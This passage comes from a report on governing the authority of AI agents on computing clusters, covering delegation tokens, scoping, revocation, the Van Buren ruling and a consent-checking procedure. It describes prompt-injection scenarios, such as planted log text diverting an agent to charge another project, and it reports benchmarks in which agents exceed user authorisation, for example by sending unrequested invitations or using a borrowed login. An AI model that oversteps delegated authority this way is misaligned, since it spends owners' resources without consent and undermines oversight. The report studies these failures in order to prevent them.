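*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging one access token for another, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else, impersonation and delegation. When an agent impersonates a researcher, its credential identifies only the researcher, so a system that receives it can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential names both the agent, as the party acting, and the researcher it works for.

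By this definition, agents on clusters mostly impersonate their users, because they run under the user's login. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that agents should have their own identities and never impersonate users. The designers of PegasusAI Studio chose to run agents as their users, partly because such an agent can't do more than the user could.

Delegation can keep that advantage, because the names on a credential don't determine the rights it carries. An agent that impersonates the researcher might hold a token that works for one project for ten minutes, while an agent with its own name might hold all of her permissions. Naming both parties doesn't by itself limit the agent, but it lets a site see which agent acted and block that agent without locking out the researcher.

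### Pilot jobs on scientific grids

Scientific grids, which link the clusters of many institutions, had this problem long before AI agents did. A physics collaboration would submit a "pilot job" to a site's queue under one credential. When the pilot started on a node, it checked that the machine worked, then fetched a job, called the payload, that a member had submitted to the collaboration's own central queue. The collaboration could therefore decide at the last moment whose work to run, and it lost fewer jobs to broken machines.

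The site's scheduler recorded only the pilot's credential. If a payload attacked another computer, the site couldn't tell from its own records whose payload it was, and couldn't bar that person without barring the whole collaboration. A payload that ran under the same local account as the pilot could also read and use the pilot's credential.

Sites on the grid that serves the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, demanded a way to trace each payload to its user. One solution was gLExec, a program that used the payload owner's credential to run the payload under that person's local account. It was awkward to install and maintain. Many sites later isolated payloads in containers instead and relied on the collaborations' records to identify users.

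An agent that starts sub-agents under its own login resembles a pilot job, because the site again sees one credential for several pieces of work. The problem was easier on the grid in one respect, because payloads came from registered people who already had credentials. An agent may create a sub-agent for a few minutes' work, so any scheme that gives each sub-agent an identity has to do so automatically.

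### How token exchange records the chain

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. An authorisation server issues the application a token, which the application presents to other services. RFC 8693 extends the standard with token exchange, in which a program gives the server an existing token and requests a new one.

In the request, the required `subject_token` represents the party the work is for, and the optional `actor_token` represents the party that will act. If the program leaves out the `actor_token`, the exchange can produce only impersonation. The `audience` or `resource` field names the service where the program will use the new token, and `scope` lists the rights the program wants. A program that lists several rights and several services is asking for every right at every service, so it can keep its request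 narrow by naming one service at a time.

Suppose the researcher's agent exchanges her token for one that names them both. It then starts a sub-agent to rerun the failed job, and the sub-agent exchanges that token for another. If the server chooses to record the chain, the last token might contain these fields:

| Field | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The party the work is for | The researcher |
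| `act` | The current actor | The sub-agent that reruns the job |
| `act` inside `act` | An earlier actor | The main agent |
| `aud` | The service that should accept the token | The cluster's scheduler |
| `scope` | The rights the token carries | Submit jobs in project A |
| `exp` | When the token expires | One hour after issue |

The researcher's original token can also include a `may_act` field, which names who may act for her. If the field names only the main agent, the server can refuse an exchange by any other program, including one that has stolen a copy of the token.

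Under the standard, a service that receives the token must base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The earlier actors listed in the token are "informational only". Suppose the university has barred the main agent because planted text diverted it. The sub-agent's token names the main agent, but the scheduler can't refuse the job on that basis. The authorisation server is a better place to stop the chain, since it can refuse the token exchange under its own policy.

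The rule is reasonable because the inner fields give a service little more than the earlier actors' names to base a decision on. They don't show what authority each actor received or when it expired, and they have no signatures of their own. The list of actors is still useful to an investigator who wants to know how a job came about.

The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting a token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but they leave the limits to each authorisation server. A server could follow the standard and still give every sub-agent all the rights of the agent that started it.

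### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With token exchange, an agent must contact the server each time it needs a narrower token. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, which lets an agent narrow a token without contacting the issuer. The protocol uses capability tokens, which carry the right to do something, much like the capabilities Hardy preferred for the compiler at Tymshare.

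The token is a series of signed blocks. The person or system that starts the chain signs the first block, which sets the permitted tools, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and the maximum number of onward steps. An agent that passes the token on adds a block stating the recipient, the reduced rights and the reason for the delegation, and signs it with its own key. In one of Prakash's examples, a coordinating agent starts with every tool and a $5.00 ceiling. It gives a research agent the search and browse tools and a $0.50 ceiling. The research agent then gives a temporary sub-agent only the search tool and a $0.10 ceiling.

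A service that receives the token checks every signature and then every restriction. If the restrictions in the successive blocks are C<sub>0</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>, …, C<sub>n</sub>, a request passes only if it satisfies

C<sub>0</sub> ∧ C<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ C<sub>n</sub>

where ∧ means "and". Adding another condition can rule out requests that used to pass, but it can't admit one that used to fail. An agent can therefore add a block without supervision. If it adds one that claims wider rights, the service rejects the token.

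When the work is finished, the last agent may add a block that reports the result and the cost. The agent writes this report about itself, so it is evidence only of what the agent claims it did. Each token has its own ceilings, and no token keeps a running total of what several sub-agents spend.

Prakash ran six kinds of attack 100 times each on a single machine, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They did not stop delegation beyond the permitted number of steps or delegation with no stated reason, because they have no rule against either. The comparison therefore mostly confirms that the new protocol has two extra rules. The rule requiring a reason is also easy to satisfy, because any text counts. The results show that the software enforces its own rules, but not how well it would resist attackers who chose their own methods.

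In ten runs with a real language model, the checks added about 2.4 milliseconds to tasks that took about 2.7 seconds. Prakash had not tried the protocol in a production system, and the protocol doesn't address an agent that misuses rights it legitimately holds.

OAuth token exchange can record the original chain in nested `act` fields, so Prakash overstates one difference from OAuth by writing that token exchange leaves no such record. However, these fields lack a signature from each agent and a statement of how much authority it passed on.

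### Six kinds of delegation

An owner can limit a link in several ways. Ibrahim and Li list six kinds of delegation, which the table applies to the researcher's case. One link can combine several kinds.

| Kind | What limits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | The agent uses the researcher's whole login |
| Scoped | A list of actions or resources | The agent may read only project A's files |
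| Conditional | A condition that must hold at the time | The agent may work only from the university's network |
| Depth-bounded | A maximum number of onward steps | The agent may start sub-agents, but they may not start others |
| Temporal | A start or end time | The agent may work until 6 p.m. |
| Group | Approval by several people | The researcher and the leader of A must both agree |

In one system, a central service keeps a live graph of people, agents, resources and the links between them. An agent may use a resource if a chain of valid delegations leads to it from a person who may use that resource, and if the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to. The service checks the graph at each request, so a change to the graph takes effect at the next request.

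Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent must meet both conditions to get access. But the proof doesn't show that the person at the start of the chain set the current task. Suppose one agent works for both the researcher and a colleague in project C, and has a session open in C for the colleague. If the researcher asks it to read C's files, the request meets both conditions, because the colleague is allowed to read them. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, using the colleague's authority for someone who lacks it. The site could prevent this by giving each user a separate agent identity.

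The basic model also uses the same delegation link for every kind of access. To let a sub-agent read files but not change them, the site has to add a condition to the link or put the files in separate parts of the graph. Ibrahim and Li let the policy writer define what counts as a narrower right.

The tests measured speed, not security. They used artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relations, and compared access checks with and without agents. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest case, though the average check took up to 2.2 times as long with agents as without. The design relies on a central service that everyone trusts and a checkpoint that intercepts every action. A university could perhaps provide both for its own cluster, but not for an outside company's model service.

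### Scope at each step and forbidden combinations

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a more exact rule for narrowing. A scope has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and a list X of combinations of actions that the agent must not perform. When authority passes from one party to the next, the system combines the first party's scope with the scope set for the second party's role:

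S<sub>1</sub> ⊓ S<sub>2</sub> = (R<sub>1</sub> ∩ R<sub>2</sub>, A<sub>1</sub> ∩ A<sub>2</sub>, D<sub>1</sub> ∩ D<sub>2</sub>, X<sub>1</sub> ∪ X<sub>2</sub>)

The calculation combines permissions with ∩, which keeps only what both lists contain, and prohibitions with ∪, which keeps everything in either list, so delegation can't add permissions or remove prohibitions. Software outside the language model does the calculation, so an agent can't widen its scope by arguing.

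The list of combinations prevents a problem that narrowing alone does not. An agent may need to read unpublished data and to send messages outside the university, but it should not do both in one session, because it could then send the data out. The system keeps a history of the whole session, including what earlier agents in the chain did, so it can block one sub-agent from sending a message after another has read the data.

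Muruaga proves that a sub-agent's reach never exceeds that of the agent above it, but the reach can stay the same at every step if nobody sets a narrower role. Muruaga also proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome, but this holds only if the list of forbidden outcomes, X, is complete and the system considers one action at a time. If it considers requests simultaneously, two sub-agents could both get approval for actions that together produce a forbidden outcome.

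Only 99 of the evaluation's 3,154 cases test chains of delegation. These chains had two to eight steps, and all 99 cases gave the expected result. The author wrote both the system and the scenarios, so this is mainly evidence that the program works as designed.

Most of the other cases test the limits on combinations and on the stated task. In InjecAgent, a public set of attacks on agents, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list X, 39.9% of these attempts succeeded, so the protection depends heavily on the list being complete. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the attacks meant to do direct harm succeeded, because they needed only one action that the agent was permitted to take.

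Muruaga also tested the system on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's command after the agent's first legitimate step, as if the attacker already controlled the model. Attempts to send data out succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases without the system and in none with it. The system also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed human approval and by 8.6 when the test simulated a person giving approval. An attacker can still avoid the limits on combinations by splitting the work between two sessions, because the history covers only one session.

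### Which standards are still drafts

RFC 8693 is a published standard, but the proposals for verifying a whole delegation chain were still drafts in 2026. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) surveyed the field in April and found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace the chain back to the original person. They add that services have no shared vocabulary for rights, so a service often can't determine whether one agent's scope is narrower than another's.

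Several drafts propose ways to fill this gap by building on token exchange. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check a chain, which differ partly in how much of it they reveal. The draft dated 15 June 2026 expires on 17 December. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for the `act` field. Its first version, from April, expires on 1 November. Internet drafts lapse after about six months unless renewed, so these dates are little guide to whether a proposal will succeed.

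The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes such standards, hosts drafts long before it approves any of them. A version of McGuinness's format on the IETF's site leaves each organisation to decide whether an actor may act for a given person. A companion draft there has each agent shown in the chain sign its own part, which would supply some of the evidence missing from the `act` field. The Agent Identity Protocol is one researcher's proposal with working code, and *Overlaying Governance* and *Bounded Agents* are research papers. A university that wants to verify chains now would itself have to choose one of these designs and connect it to its scheduler.

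### Three sub-agents repair one job

Suppose the researcher has allowed her agent 24 GPU-hours for tests and 40 for the rerun, all from project A. The agent starts three sub-agents. One reads the log, one runs the tests and one reruns the job. Each should receive only what appears in all three of these sets:

scope = (what she holds) ∩ (what she granted) ∩ (what the sub-task needs)

For an amount, such as GPU-hours, this means taking the smallest of the three figures. "What she holds" should include only what she may use for this work, which here means A's hours and not B's.

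| Sub-agent | What she holds | What she granted | What the main agent says it needs | Resulting scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log reader | Files in A and B | The failed job's files in A, to read | Logs in A and B, to compare failures | The failed job's files in A, to read |
| Tester | 10,000 GPU-hours in A | 24 GPU-hours in A | 30 GPU-hours in A | 24 GPU-hours in A |
| Rerunner | 10,000 GPU-hours in A | 40 GPU-hours in A | 38 GPU-hours in A | 38 GPU-hours in A |

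Her grant limits the first two sub-agents, and the sub-task limits the third. If A had only 20 GPU-hours left, the tester's limit would fall to 20 and the rerun couldn't go ahead.

The figures for what each sub-task needs are the least reliable, because the main agent supplies them. If planted text has diverted the main agent, it may claim that every sub-agent needs everything. Even then, no sub-agent can charge B, because the researcher's grant still applies. Like a stated purpose, the grant should be stored where the agent can't edit it, and the agent should not calculate the result.

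If all three sub-agents use the researcher's login instead, the log reader, which is the most exposed to planted text, can also submit jobs. If the log contains an instruction to resubmit under project B, the log reader can do so directly, and Slurm records only the researcher's name. The site can't tell which sub-agent was responsible, and it can't block that sub-agent's login without also blocking the other two and the researcher.

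Organisations often run agents on shared credentials. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat them as separate identities.

With separate credentials, the log reader has no right to submit anything. It could still repeat the planted instruction in its report, and the main agent could pass that instruction to the rerunner. The rerunner would try to charge B, and the scheduler would refuse the job if it checked the rerunner's scope. An instruction to run a different job in A would be harder to stop, because the scope allows a job of up to 38 GPU-hours there.

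Separate credentials also fail if the sub-agents can read one another's files. On an ordinary cluster, every program running under the researcher's account can open her home directory, where her login may be saved. A log-reading sub-agent with a narrow token could then use her login instead. The grid sites had the same problem with payloads that could read the pilot's credential. Here too, the site would have to run each sub-agent under a separate local account or in a container without access to her files.

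### How to withdraw authority

Revoking an agent's authority should also revoke any authority passed on through it. If the researcher withdraws her grant from the main agent, all three sub-agents should lose their authority. If she withdraws it only from the log reader, the other two can continue. She should still check any diagnosis they received from the log reader, since revoking its credential doesn't undo the diagnosis's influence on later work.

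The designs above differ in how well they do this. Token exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so cancelling the researcher's token may leave the sub-agents' tokens working until they expire. Jones and colleagues explain that a site may pass the cancellation on, but the standard doesn't provide this by default. The Agent Identity Protocol mostly relies on tokens that last less than an hour. If the researcher cancels her grant ten minutes after issuing a one-hour token, a sub-agent could still submit jobs for another 50 minutes.

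The live graph in *Overlaying Governance* responds faster. Once the site removes the link from the researcher to the main agent, every agent below that link fails its next check unless another valid chain leads to it. For example, if a colleague has also delegated work to the tester, the tester can continue working for the colleague. However, every service has to consult the graph each time, whereas a service can check a signed token without a central authority.

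None of these methods stops a job that is already running. Suppose the leader of A withdraws consent two hours into the rerun, when its four GPUs have used 8 of the 38 GPU-hours. The rerunner's token may expire soon afterwards, but the scheduler doesn't need a token to keep the job running, so the job will use the other 30 GPU-hours unless someone cancels it.

The site should therefore block the main agent first, so that it can't start replacement sub-agents, then block the existing sub-agents and cancel their queued and running jobs. To find those jobs, the site needs a record of which sub-agent submitted each one. Slurm's record of the researcher's name doesn't provide this. The leader may prefer to let the rerun finish, since stopping it could waste the 8 GPU-hours already used. That would be new consent to use the remaining 30 GPU-hours, and the leader should give it explicitly.

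## Whether permission alone is enough

A site could avoid most of this checking by treating its access controls as a complete statement of what users and their agents may do. On this view, permission alone is enough, so any job that Slurm accepts is authorised, and a site that dislikes the result should change its settings. There are good arguments for this view, and the US Supreme Court adopted something close to it in 2021 when it interpreted the main US law against hacking.

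### The case for treating permission as sufficient

With access controls, people can learn about a limit when they try to cross it. A researcher who tries to charge a job to a project she doesn't belong to gets an error message at once. But the rule against using project B's hours for project A's work may be in a policy she accepted a year ago, and the wishes of B's leader may be in an email she never opened. It seems unfair to punish her for breaking a rule she could easily have missed, particularly if the site could have blocked the job.

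A scheduler also applies its rules consistently. If the site enforces associations, Slurm rejects a job without one, whatever the user's reason. Purpose and benefit require judgement. Two reasonable reviewers may disagree about whether a parameter sweep is part of a repair, so a researcher can't plan her work around a rule based on those criteria.

The argument about punishment is probably the strongest. Terms of use forbid a lot of trivial behaviour. If any breach makes a use unauthorised, and unauthorised use of a computer is a crime, a student who checks football scores on a university machine may be a criminal.

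Relying on permission also makes the site responsible for applying the policy, and the site is best able to do it. It can change a setting once for everybody, whereas hundreds of users would each have to interpret the policy. This matters more with agents, because an agent may never have read the policy but still can't run a job that the scheduler rejects.

### What permission leaves out

Access controls give notice only when they block a request, so the argument about notice is weaker than it looks. When an agent omits the project name and Slurm charges the wrong default project, nobody gets an error message. An accepted job shows that the researcher's account works, but not that the leader of B agreed to the charge.

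Consistency doesn't help if the settings are wrong. Suppose an administrator means to give a project 10,000 GPU-hours but types 100,000. Slurm will consistently let the project's members use 90,000 hours that nobody granted. If permission were enough, all of those hours would be authorised because of a typing error.

Even correctly set permissions usually allow much more than any one task needs. An administrator adds the researcher to a project when she joins, without knowing which jobs she will need to run next year. In the running example, her permission covers 14,000 GPU-hours and the task needs 40. Planted text can redirect an agent to uses that the permission allows but the task doesn't require, and ROME mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that its developers had set aside for training. In both cases, the agent can do the wrong thing because its proper work requires much the same abilities.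 Siu and colleagues similarly define action alignment so that an action can violate it even when the agent is technically able to perform that action.

Sites should narrow each permission until it matches the task, as someone who thinks permission is enough might argue. A token that allows 38 GPU-hours in project A removes most of the gap between the permission and the task. But software can count GPU-hours and compare project names much more easily than it can tell whether a simulation belongs to A's research, or whether a collaborator has promised the results to a company. Someone still has to judge the bad uses that narrower permissions let through.

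### Van Buren v. United States

The Supreme Court's case concerned a police sergeant in Georgia, Nathan Van Buren, who could search a law-enforcement database from the computer in his patrol car. His department allowed such searches only for police work. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court limits broad reading of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021), an FBI informant paid him $5,000 to look up a licence plate. Prosecutors won a felony conviction against him under the CFAA, the hacking law at issue in the Facebook and Amazon disputes.

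The CFAA covers access "without authorization" and access that "exceeds" authorisation, which means using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Van Buren's job gave him access to the database, so the case depended on the second kind. The court had to decide whether being allowed to look up a plate for police work still "entitled" him to the record when he wanted it for money.

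Lower courts had disagreed about whether purpose mattered. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that it did not, and reversed the judgment against Van Buren. The Court's official summary calls the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or can't access a computer system, and the same is true of a particular area within it. As Lawfare explains, the statute's first clause then covers outsiders who have no access, and the second covers insiders who enter an area that is closed to them.

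A note by the law firm Fisher Phillips, *SCOTUS Decision Ushers in the “Gates Up or Down” Era for Employers*, quotes the opinion's example of two folders. Someone who may take information from "Folder Y" does not violate the CFAA by taking it for a prohibited purpose, but he does violate it by taking information from "Folder X", to which he lacks access.

The majority relied on the statute's wording and structure, and on Congress's removal of an earlier reference to purpose. It also warned that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity" (quoted in Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*). Under that reading, guilt could also depend on how an employer had worded its policy. If one employer banned *using* a database for private purposes and another banned *accessing* it for private purposes, only the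 second employer's staff might commit a crime by breaking the rule.

Justice Thomas dissented, joined by two other justices. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, he relied on the text, the history of the statute and "ordinary principles of property law". The appeal to property law resembles the argument that permission alone is not enough, since an owner who lends something for one use has not lent it for every use.

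Stinson's *Justices Clarify Scope of Anti Hacking Law* notes that the majority recognised that the search clearly violated the department's policy, but thought the CFAA "ill-fitted" to misuse of information that employees may access. The department could still discipline an officer for the same search.

The ruling also leaves it partly unclear what counts as a gate. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* interprets the opinion to mean that a human resources manual is not enough, and that the employer has to close the area to that user. But Akin Gump points out that the court did not say how a wrongdoer must get around the gate. Lower courts have applied the test differently, according to *The CFAA “Gates-Up-or-Down” Metaphor Is Baffling Courts*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog that discusses a 2022 decision in Utah. If the leader of project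 A wrote to the researcher that she could no longer use the project at all, but Slurm still accepted her jobs, it would be uncertain whether the gate was down.

Project B is like Folder Y because the researcher belongs to it and Slurm accepts her jobs there. An agent that charges B for project A's work therefore probably doesn't exceed authorised access under the CFAA. Project C is more like Folder X, because she doesn't belong to it. The analogy is loose, because the clause covers obtaining or altering information, and GPU-hours are not obviously information. Other laws, such as those on fraud, might also apply.

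### Different answers for different consequences

Whether a use was authorised therefore depends partly on the consequences of the answer. The table applies this to the agent that charges B for 38 GPU-hours of A's work.

| Decision | What it depends on | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Slurm runs the job | The association and the quota | It runs |
| Whether the site corrects the charge | The rule that computing units stay within their project | It should correct the charge |
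| Whether the site suspends the researcher | The site's rules, and what she knew or should have known | Probably not for a first mistake |
| Whether a funder can recover money | The terms of B's award | Possibly, if it paid only for B's research |
| Whether someone can sue for breach of contract | A binding agreement that prohibits the use, and usually a loss | Possibly |
| Whether she violated the CFAA | Whether B was closed to her | Probably not |

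These answers are compatible. hiQ escaped liability under the CFAA but was still liable under its contract with LinkedIn. The researcher who mined bitcoin lost access to the supercomputers without anyone having to prove a computer crime.

Most arguments that permission alone is enough are about punishment, and they are strong on that point, because people should have clear notice before they face prison or lose their access. But fair notice does not affect whether B's leader, the university and the funder agreed to the charge for A's job. They had not agreed, so the charge was unauthorised in this report's sense, and the site can correct it without blaming anybody.

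### How often agents overstep when nothing stops them

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents go further than the user asked when their tools allow it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present AuthorizationBench, which deliberately leaves unauthorised actions unblocked. They collected 44 documented cases of agents that exceeded their instructions, from sources such as news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers. For each case, they recorded the instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions fell outside it. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts a reply containing sensitive code.

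Zhang and colleagues turned these cases into simulated tasks, then created 242 more by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286. An agent can complete every task without overstepping, and no access control blocks it if it oversteps. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but doesn't watch it work.

The researchers ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. The lowest rate for any configuration was 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for Z.ai's GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's agent software. Across all configurations, more reasoning made almost no difference to the rate. Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, so completing the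 task is not evidence that an agent stayed within its instructions.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under a benign pressure (23.5%) than under a malicious injection (17.6%). One benign pressure is an approved procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut, much like a long queue on a cluster. Developers may have trained models to resist injected commands more than inconvenience, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

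Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of work (odds ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.48 to 0.75). This doesn't prove that asking prevented oversteps, because agents may ask more often in tasks that are easier to get right. The simulated user also always replied and had instructions to refuse any listed overstep, whereas a real researcher may be asleep or may approve without reading. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, the first question came after the first overstep, too late to prevent it.

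Zhang and colleagues' estimate that an agent will overstep in one of every five delegated tasks is too high for everyday work, because the benchmark's tasks derive from known failures and each puts some pressure on the agent. However, the benchmark counts only the oversteps its designers listed in advance, so it may miss others. A single run without an overstep is also weak reassurance. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, agents overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration.

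Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, leave attackers out altogether. Their Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks, each designed with an authorised route that is sufficient and an unauthorised shortcut that is tempting. They define the boundary of a task as

B = (D, T, S, H)

where D is the data the agent may access, T is the tools it may use, S is the scope of the task, and H is how long the agent may go on acting or keep its results. An agent drifts if any of its actions crosses any part of this boundary without an attacker's prompting.

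In one task, a user asks for a poll to schedule a meeting. The agent should create the poll, close it after at least four people have voted, and report the winning time. One of the polling tool's responses includes a recommendation to send a calendar invitation. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent invitations the user hadn't asked for, then listed them in its final message as completed work. Nothing in the run suggests it was trying to hide anything.

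Cao and colleagues tested 13 models and evaluated 25,207 runs. The six models that completed more than 90% of their tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick drifted least, in 3% of runs, but completed only 27% of its tasks, so it may have stayed within the boundary mainly by doing little. Making one model plan first and then carry out the plan cut its drift from 61% to 8%, but also cut its success rate from 93% to 24%.

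Most of the drift was avoidable. For 86.18% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without drifting. Agents completed another 35 tasks only by drifting, and never completed the rest.

The drift rates are much higher than those in AuthorizationBench, partly because of how Cao and colleagues chose the tasks. A task passed their automatic check only if agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. The researchers revised tasks that failed and sent the rest to human reviewers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models in these trials, later had the highest drift rate of all, which the selection may have inflated. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents drift in ordinary use.

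Some of the boundaries are also debatable. In the polling task, the user asks for a follow-up that suits "the team's familiarity with each other". An agent could reasonably think this calls for looking up the voters' profiles, but the benchmark counts doing so as drift, and it was the most common overstep in that task. When one person audited 20 tasks, only 14 met the standard for a workable authorised route.

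The two studies seem to disagree about whether more capable agents overstep more. Cao and colleagues find a strong association between completing tasks and drifting, while Zhang and colleagues find none. The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement. Most configurations in AuthorizationBench completed about 95% of tasks, so they differed little in capability. The drift benchmark includes weak models that often do too little to overstep.

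Neither benchmark specifically measures the use of compute. AuthorizationBench has no category for it among its types of work or harm. The largest group of tasks in the drift benchmark concerns IT and cloud services, but the benchmark doesn't count processor time. We therefore can't use either to estimate how often an agent on a cluster would exceed a GPU limit or charge the wrong project. Both are still evidence that permission alone isn't enough, because the agents' tools allowed the oversteps, and a site that checked only permission would have recorded no problem.

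### One procedure with three outcomes

Permission is therefore one of six criteria for deciding whether an agent should go ahead:

1. **Permission:** does the access-control system let this credential do this?
2. **Task source:** does each part of the action trace back to someone entitled to decide it?
3. **Owners' consent:** has every party with a say agreed, on terms that cover the agent and are still in force?
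4. **Purpose:** does the use serve the purpose for which the owner granted access?
5. **Beneficiary:** have the owners agreed to support whoever gains from it?
6. **Delegation:** is every link from the principal to this process valid, and does the use fit within the narrowest grant?

Each criterion gets one of three marks. It is *met* if there is good evidence for it. It is *open* if information is missing, or if someone who could agree has not yet answered. It has *failed* if a binding rule or an entitled party excludes the use. The outcome is then:

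- **refuse** if any criterion has failed;
- **ask** if none has failed but at least one is open;
- **allow** if all six are met.

If a failed condition scores 0, an open one 1 and a met one 2, the lowest score determines the outcome. An average would let a useful job for a good cause make up for missing consent. Siu and colleagues likewise don't let one of their four properties make up for another. A reviewer should also compare the job with the task the researcher set, even if the agent is now pursuing something else.

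Asking means putting the question to whoever has the authority to decide, and waiting for the answer before using the resource. The researcher can raise a limit she set, but only the site can change a site rule. A refusal applies only to the proposed use, so the agent can still explain the problem and suggest another way to finish the task.

The table applies the procedure to four versions of the rerun. The university in this example lets agents submit jobs by themselves. In the fourth version, the repaired job needs more memory than an ordinary node has. The university and A's leader have approved the researcher's use of a group of large-memory nodes, but an administrator has not yet given her access to them in Slurm.

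| Criterion | 38 GPU-hours in A | 46 GPU-hours in A | 38 GPU-hours charged to B, because of a line in the log | 38 GPU-hours in A, on the large-memory nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Met | Met | Met | Open: Slurm rejects the job until an administrator adds her |
| Task source | Met | Open: she set a limit of 40 | Failed: the log's author can't choose who pays | Met |
| Owners' consent | Met | Met | Failed: hours stay within their project | Met |
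| Purpose | Met | Met | Failed: B's hours are for B's research | Met |
| Beneficiary | Met | Met | Failed: A gains at B's expense | Met |
| Delegation | Met | Open: her grant to the agent stops at 40 | Failed: she granted hours in A only | Met |
| **Outcome** | **Allow** | **Ask the researcher** | **Refuse** | **Ask an administrator** |

In the second version, the researcher only has to approve six more GPU-hours. In the third, asking her would not help, because she can't give B's hours to A. The agent should run the job in A instead and tell her about the line in the log.

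The fourth version meets every criterion except permission. Everyone entitled to agree has agreed, so the use is authorised in the wider sense, but the agent still shouldn't look for a way around the scheduler. It might find a labmate's saved login that already works on the large-memory nodes. Submitting the job with that login would be a different use, and it would fail on consent and delegation because the labmate has not lent the agent his account. The permission may also be missing on purpose, for example because the administrator is keeping new users off the nodes during repairs.

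### When criteria conflict or evidence is missing

Under the procedure, a use that fails one criterion is unauthorised even if it meets the others. For example, if an urgent rerun serves project A's purpose but the site has banned agents from submitting jobs, the agent doesn't submit it. The ban may be a bad rule for that case, but only the site can make an exception.

When two people give conflicting instructions, the agent should follow the one with authority over the matter, even if the other is more senior or wrote last. Either A's leader or the researcher can stop the agent from using A's hours through her account, but neither can require the other to agree.

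One person can also give conflicting instructions, which is one of the pressures AuthorizationBench includes. Suppose the researcher's saved settings require the agent to ask before every submission, but this evening she tells it to rerun the job as soon as it has fixed the fault. The newer, more specific instruction is better evidence of what she wants, so the agent can rerun that job without asking and keep asking about others. If she wants the job finished by morning and under 40 GPU-hours, and the agent can't do both, it should tell her and let her choose.

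When evidence is missing, the agent should normally wait, because GPU-hours can't be returned once a job has used them. Meanwhile, it can read the log, correct the script and estimate how many GPU-hours the rerun will need. If nobody answers by midnight, the criterion is still unresolved, because a lack of reply doesn't count as consent. A good question gives the person enough information to decide quickly, for example by explaining that the job needs 46 GPU-hours instead of 40, all from project A, because the first estimate was too low.

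Constant questions have the same drawbacks as Arizona's approval rule, but owners can reduce them by answering common ones in advance. The university might let any agent use up to 2 GPU-hours a day on tests in its user's own project without further approval, if the project's leader agrees. An agent that needs half a GPU-hour to confirm a fault could then go ahead, while one that needs 300 would have to ask, and neither could set the threshold itself.

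If evidence is missing before a job runs, it is reasonable to wait, because a delay usually does less harm than a wrong use. Someone reviewing the job after it has finished should instead treat missing evidence as a reason not to punish. If Slurm shows 38 GPU-hours charged to B and nobody kept the agent's own record, the site can correct the charge but doesn't know what caused it. It can ask her to keep a record next time, but it should suspend her only if it has evidence that she knew about the charge or ignored a clear warning.

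## How a system can check each use as it happens

A person can work through the six criteria for one job, but an agent may submit dozens in a night. To make the same decision before each job runs, software needs a written rule, reliable facts to compare with the rule, and a point at which it can stop the job, and the rule is often the easiest of these to provide.

### Roles, attributes and continuing use

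Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, such as "member of project A", and gives each user one or more roles. Membership of a Slurm project works much like a role. Roles suit standing decisions, because the leader of A can admit the researcher once without reviewing each of her jobs. They work badly when permission depends on purpose, because a cluster with 200 projects and three purposes in each would need 600 roles, and someone would still have to give the agent the right one for each task.

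Attribute-based access control allows or denies each request based on facts about the user, the resource, the action and the circumstances. A rule might allow a job if it charges A, its purpose is repair, the researcher asked for it and the date is before Friday. The site can add conditions without creating new roles, but each fact has to come from a source the agent can't edit.

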